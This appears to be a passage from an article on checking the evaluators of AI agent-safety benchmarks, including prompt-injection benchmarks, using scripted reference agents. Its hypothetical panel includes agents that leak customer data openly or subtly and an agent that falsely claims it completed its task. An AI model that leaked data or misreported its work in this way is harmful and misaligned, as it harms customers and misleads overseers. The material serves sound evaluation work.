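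The same problem affects safety scores for agents. WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, describes much of the agents' current security as "security by incompetence" (cited in Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*). The office company could check whether each candidate assistant can email a delivery date to a supplier, whether it can look up a customer's record, and whether it will send that record to a colleague who is entitled to see it. An assistant that can't do the first two may have leaked nothing only because it was unable to. One that can do both but refuses the third may be refusing everything that involves customer data.

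The company should not copy the scoring rule, though. Ge and colleagues are measuring whether a feature works, so a harness that can't read files should fail. But an assistant that can't send email hasn't leaked anything, so it would be wrong to record a leak. The company should report such runs separately, as tests that gave no evidence about safety.

### A panel for the office assistant

Suppose 50 of the company's 100 tasks are harmless requests, such as a question about a delivery date, and the other 50 ask for customer data that the assistant must not send. Safety is the percentage of all 100 tasks in which no customer data leaves the company. Usefulness is the percentage of the 50 harmless tasks that the assistant completes. The company runs six reference agents.

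| Agent | What it does | Safety | Usefulness | What a different score would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant and useful | Does the harmless tasks and declines the others with a reason | 100 | 100 | Lower safety: false alarms. Lower usefulness: the evaluator rejects good work, or some tasks are impossible |
| Inert | Takes no action and returns an empty reply | 100 | 0 | Lower safety: messages left over from an earlier run. Higher usefulness: tasks that count as finished before they start |
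| Constant-answer | Ends every run by claiming that it did the task and protected customer data | 100 | 0 | Higher usefulness: the judge accepts the claim without checking it |
| Blatant violator | Emails a whole customer record outside the company and does nothing else | 0 | 0 | Higher safety: the mail server or the evaluator misses the message. Higher usefulness: any email counts as work |
| Rule-breaking finisher | Does the harmless tasks correctly, and also emails a whole record outside in all 100 tasks | 0 | 100 | Higher safety: good work distracts the evaluator from the leak. Lower usefulness: the leak affects the wrong score |
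| Subtle violator | Works like the finisher, but leaks one account number in an ordinary reply | 0 | 100 | Higher safety: the evaluator catches only obvious leaks |

The inert and constant-answer agents are negative controls for usefulness, not for safety. If the company multiplied the usefulness and safety scores, only the compliant agent should score above zero.

Several agents differ in only one respect, so comparing their scores helps to locate a fault in the evaluator. The finisher and the compliant agent do the same harmless work, but only the finisher leaks. The blatant violator leaks the same record as the finisher but skips the work. If the evaluator gives the blatant violator 0 for safety and the finisher 30, the completed work must have influenced the safety score, because the leaks are the same. If the finisher scores 0 and the subtle violator scores 60, the evaluator can detect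 a leak amid good work but misses small leaks.

The company can add other agents to address particular concerns, such as a compliant agent that takes another route or one that leaks in a chosen share of tasks. It will still need people to label a sample of real runs.

### Expectations first, then results task by task

The company should write down the expected verdict for each agent on each task before it runs anything. Otherwise almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. For example, if the inert agent scores 38 for usefulness, someone may decide that doing nothing was the right response in those tasks. If that is true, the company should have classed them as requests to decline beforehand.

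*CatchBench* compares early warnings of failure with a fixed standard of 0.70 on two sets of runs. Its developers settled the comparisons for one set before scoring. They chose the comparisons for the other set after seeing its scores, and they label those exploratory. Developers of other benchmarks can likewise mark any expectation about a control that they revised after the run.

A rule-based evaluator should match the expected scores exactly. A judge model will make some mistakes, so the company also has to decide in advance how many it will accept.

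Average scores can hide where the mistakes are. Suppose that on 100 tasks the compliant agent scores 98 for safety and the finisher scores 2. The evaluator appears to be wrong 2% of the time for each agent. If the mistakes fall on the same two tasks, the evaluator has reversed its verdict there. If they fall on different tasks, the evaluator fails both agents on two tasks and passes both on two others, so those four tasks can't distinguish a leaking assistant from a compliant one. Mistakes can also cancel out when an agent leaks in only half the tasks. An evaluator that misses five leaks and raises five false alarms would still give that agent the expected score of 50.

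A task-by-task check also helps with tasks that every real agent fails. In *Doc2Harness*, 19 models each built three harnesses, and all 57 harnesses failed the same 56 tests. Those tests may be very hard, or some may be impossible to pass. A reference harness that passed them would show that they are possible, but the specification merges features of 12 products, so no existing product meets all of it. The developers would have to write reference solutions for at least those 56 tests.

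### Which changes call for a new run

After a change to one task, the company needs to rerun the six agents only on that task. After a change to the mail server, the harness or any other part of the environment, it should rerun the whole panel. If only the judge model or its instructions have changed, the company can have the new judge score the stored trajectories.

Chen recommends automating this, which makes sense because the person who changes the harness may not know that the scoring depends on it. *CatchBench* has a checker that recomputes its published scores from stored predictions without calling a model. The checker requires an exact match for all but four results, which may differ by up to 0.005.

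The company must also record exactly which judge it used. In the audit of computer-use benchmarks, two models from different companies labelled all 150 runs, but the records for one list it only as a Claude Sonnet model, without the revision. Anyone who repeats the labelling with a newer Sonnet might get different answers. People reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed, so the missing revision matters most for the other 46.

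### Tuning the evaluator until the panel passes

When a control fails, developers naturally fix the evaluator and run the panel again. The panel is meant to prompt such fixes, but after enough rounds the evaluator may pass because they have fitted it to those particular runs.

A judge can pass by luck alone. Suppose the company accepts a judge that makes at most two mistakes on 100 control runs. A judge that is wrong on 5% of such runs has about a 12% chance of passing. If the developers try ten versions of its instructions, all with the same 5% error rate, and the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. In practice the versions would share many mistakes, since they read the same runs, so the chance would be somewhere between 12% and 72%. On 100 new control runs, the version they chose would again have only about a 12% chance of passing.

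The company can guard against this by keeping some controls away from the people who develop the evaluator. Someone else should write these controls and include at least one kind of leak that the developers' own controls don't contain. The company runs them once, when the evaluator is otherwise finished. If the developers change the evaluator because of the results, those controls have become part of development, and the company needs new ones for the next test.

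It also helps to record how many versions of the evaluator the developers tried, because the same score is better evidence if the evaluator passed on the first attempt than if it passed on the tenth.

### Publishing the controls that fail

If a developer publishes only the final panel, in which every agent scored as it should, readers won't learn about the faults that the controls found. Some of those faults may have affected earlier results.

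*RoboBugBench* (2026), which tests automated repairs to robot software, is more open about this. Its evaluator at first had a false-rejection rate of 43.8%, which the developers traced to a fault in the grader. After they recalibrated it, it wrongly rejected one of six cases and wrongly accepted two of eight. They report these results as fractions because percentages would suggest more precision than so few cases support. They also withdrew an earlier comparison that had looked better but was between results that were not comparable.

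*RoboBugBench* lists three further faults in its own checks. A stationary robot could satisfy one criterion meant to show activity. One validation check was mathematically incapable of failing. One measuring instrument had degraded until it always gave the same reading, yet it still passed its own tests. The developers concluded that a check whose result can become constant is worse than no check. The office company could test the panel for this fault by switching off the evaluator's leak detection and confirming that the three violators' safety scores rise.

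*CatchBench* published two whole data sets that had not met its standard. The developers had planted faults in real agent runs, and they set five conditions for using the results as evidence:

- The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
- No simple rule can find it from traces of how the developers planted it.
- The altered runs otherwise resemble the clean ones.
- The labels don't depend on any of the detectors under test.
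- People have confirmed that the fault is real.

The first data set failed the second condition because a simple rule found every planted fault from a marker left by the editing. The second data set didn't have that marker, but its results on the first three conditions were inconclusive. For one kind of fault, checks for shortcuts found nothing, but the developers didn't count this as a pass because their positive controls had too little power to make them confident that the checks would have found a shortcut if one existed. Neither data set had met the fifth condition. The developers still publish the scores, but they state that the scores are not evidence of which method is better.

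*CatchBench* also reports the score of a trivial method next to the range of scores for serious ones, a kind of baseline the Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends. In one test, methods must identify permissions that an agent doesn't need. Flagging every permission gets an F1 of 0.601, while the serious methods range from 0.020 to 0.695. Without the trivial score, a reader might think 0.60 was a respectable result.

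For the office benchmark, the published report should include:

- each reference agent's script, or a description if publishing the script would help someone cheat
- the expected and observed scores, with the number of tasks on which they differ
- the cause of each difference, and whether the company changed the task, the evaluator or the control
- the results of the held-out controls and the number of evaluator versions tried
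- the versions of the harness, the judge and its instructions

### What agent-safety benchmarks do now

The survey by Li and colleagues covers 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. It classifies them by six features, such as the realism of the environment and the method for judging whether an agent was unsafe. The features don't include whether the developers ran control agents, so the survey gives no figure for how common the practice is.

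Many benchmarks need such controls. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues classify, 24 score only safety, so they can't distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything. Another 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them, and one tests for excessive refusal. AgentHarm is among the 24 even though it includes harmless versions of its tasks, so some of these benchmarks may already have the tasks they need to measure usefulness.

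Li and colleagues propose that every new benchmark report eight things, including a joint measure of safety and usefulness, the rate of refusals on harmless tasks and an audit of any judge model. The list does not include control agents, but a panel of them could form part of the judge audit. Of the 45 entries in their comparison, which include five related data sets and defences, 26 omit a basic detail such as the number of tasks or tools.

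One of their results shows where a control would help. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had an attack success rate of 1.00, the worst possible, but all three scored 0.00 on InjecAgent, which also tests resistance to planted instructions. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo.

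Li and colleagues conclude that the three models really are vulnerable to AgentDojo's attacks, because models ranked similarly across most of its simulated workplaces. The rankings would agree just as well if the code reversed every verdict, though the conclusion may still be right, since the two benchmarks use different attacks. Running an inert agent would be an easy way to check for a reversal. It obeys no planted instructions, so its attack success rate on AgentDojo should be zero, and a rate of 1.00 would mean that the verdict was reversed.

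The useful control for InjecAgent is an agent that obeys every planted instruction. Ten of the 12 models had an attack success rate of zero, which could mean they resisted the attacks or the evaluator rarely registers a successful one. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of 0.42 shows that the evaluator registers some successful attacks, and the obedient agent would show whether it registers all of them.

### Two reference trajectories for every task

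*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses references on a much larger scale. It measures which of two conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness, an agent favours. Each of its 4,335 tasks has two reference trajectories, one favouring each value. Each trajectory can serve as a positive control for one value and a negative control for the other, because neither is the wrong answer.

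The researchers first replayed all 8,670 trajectories to check that they ran. Then six psychologists read both trajectories for 120 tasks, without labels, and said which value each one favoured. The majority was right for 228 of the 240 trajectories, or 95.0%. This second check is useful for any control whose misbehaviour is open to interpretation. If people can't see that the subtle violator has leaked anything, the company can't fairly blame a judge for missing it.

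Dong, Feng and colleagues also tested the link between checkpoints and scores by deliberately breaking it. Each reference trajectory has checkpoints, which are observable actions that indicate its value. In 1,200 real runs, the scoring criteria favoured the value whose checkpoints the agent mostly met 90.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 12.8% when the researchers swapped the two sets of checkpoints and to 39.5% when they used random labels, so the comparison does not always report agreement. The 90.6% is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers, as they acknowledge, derived the scoring criteria from the same checkpoints.

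They tested the judge model separately on 100 agents' trajectories, and it agreed with psychologists 92% of the time on which value, if either, the agent clearly favoured. The most direct control test would be to give the judge both reference trajectories for every task. Each should score high on its own value and low on the other. If a pair didn't, the judge, its criteria or the reference would need checking for that task.

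### The cost of a panel

Reference agents take time to write and check. Dong, Feng and colleagues had psychologists review 10,240 candidate trajectories. The psychologists accepted 7,544, repaired 925, rewrote 201 and removed 1,570, so about a quarter were not good enough as first written.

The office company's panel is much smaller. The inert and constant-answer agents need no work on individual tasks. The compliant agent needs 100 scripts, and the finisher can reuse them with one added step. The subtle violator takes the most thought, because someone has to fit a small leak into each reply and check that it breaks the rule. Running six agents on 100 tasks takes 600 runs. If the company tests ten candidates five times on each task, this adds 12% to the 5,000 candidate runs, and scripted agents don't need a model.

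A company that can't afford to run the whole panel could run the inert and constant-answer agents on every task and the others on 20 randomly chosen tasks. If an evaluator fault affects 10 of the 100 tasks, a sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one. If it affects only two tasks, the chance is 36%, so a clean result on the sample would be weak evidence against rare faults.
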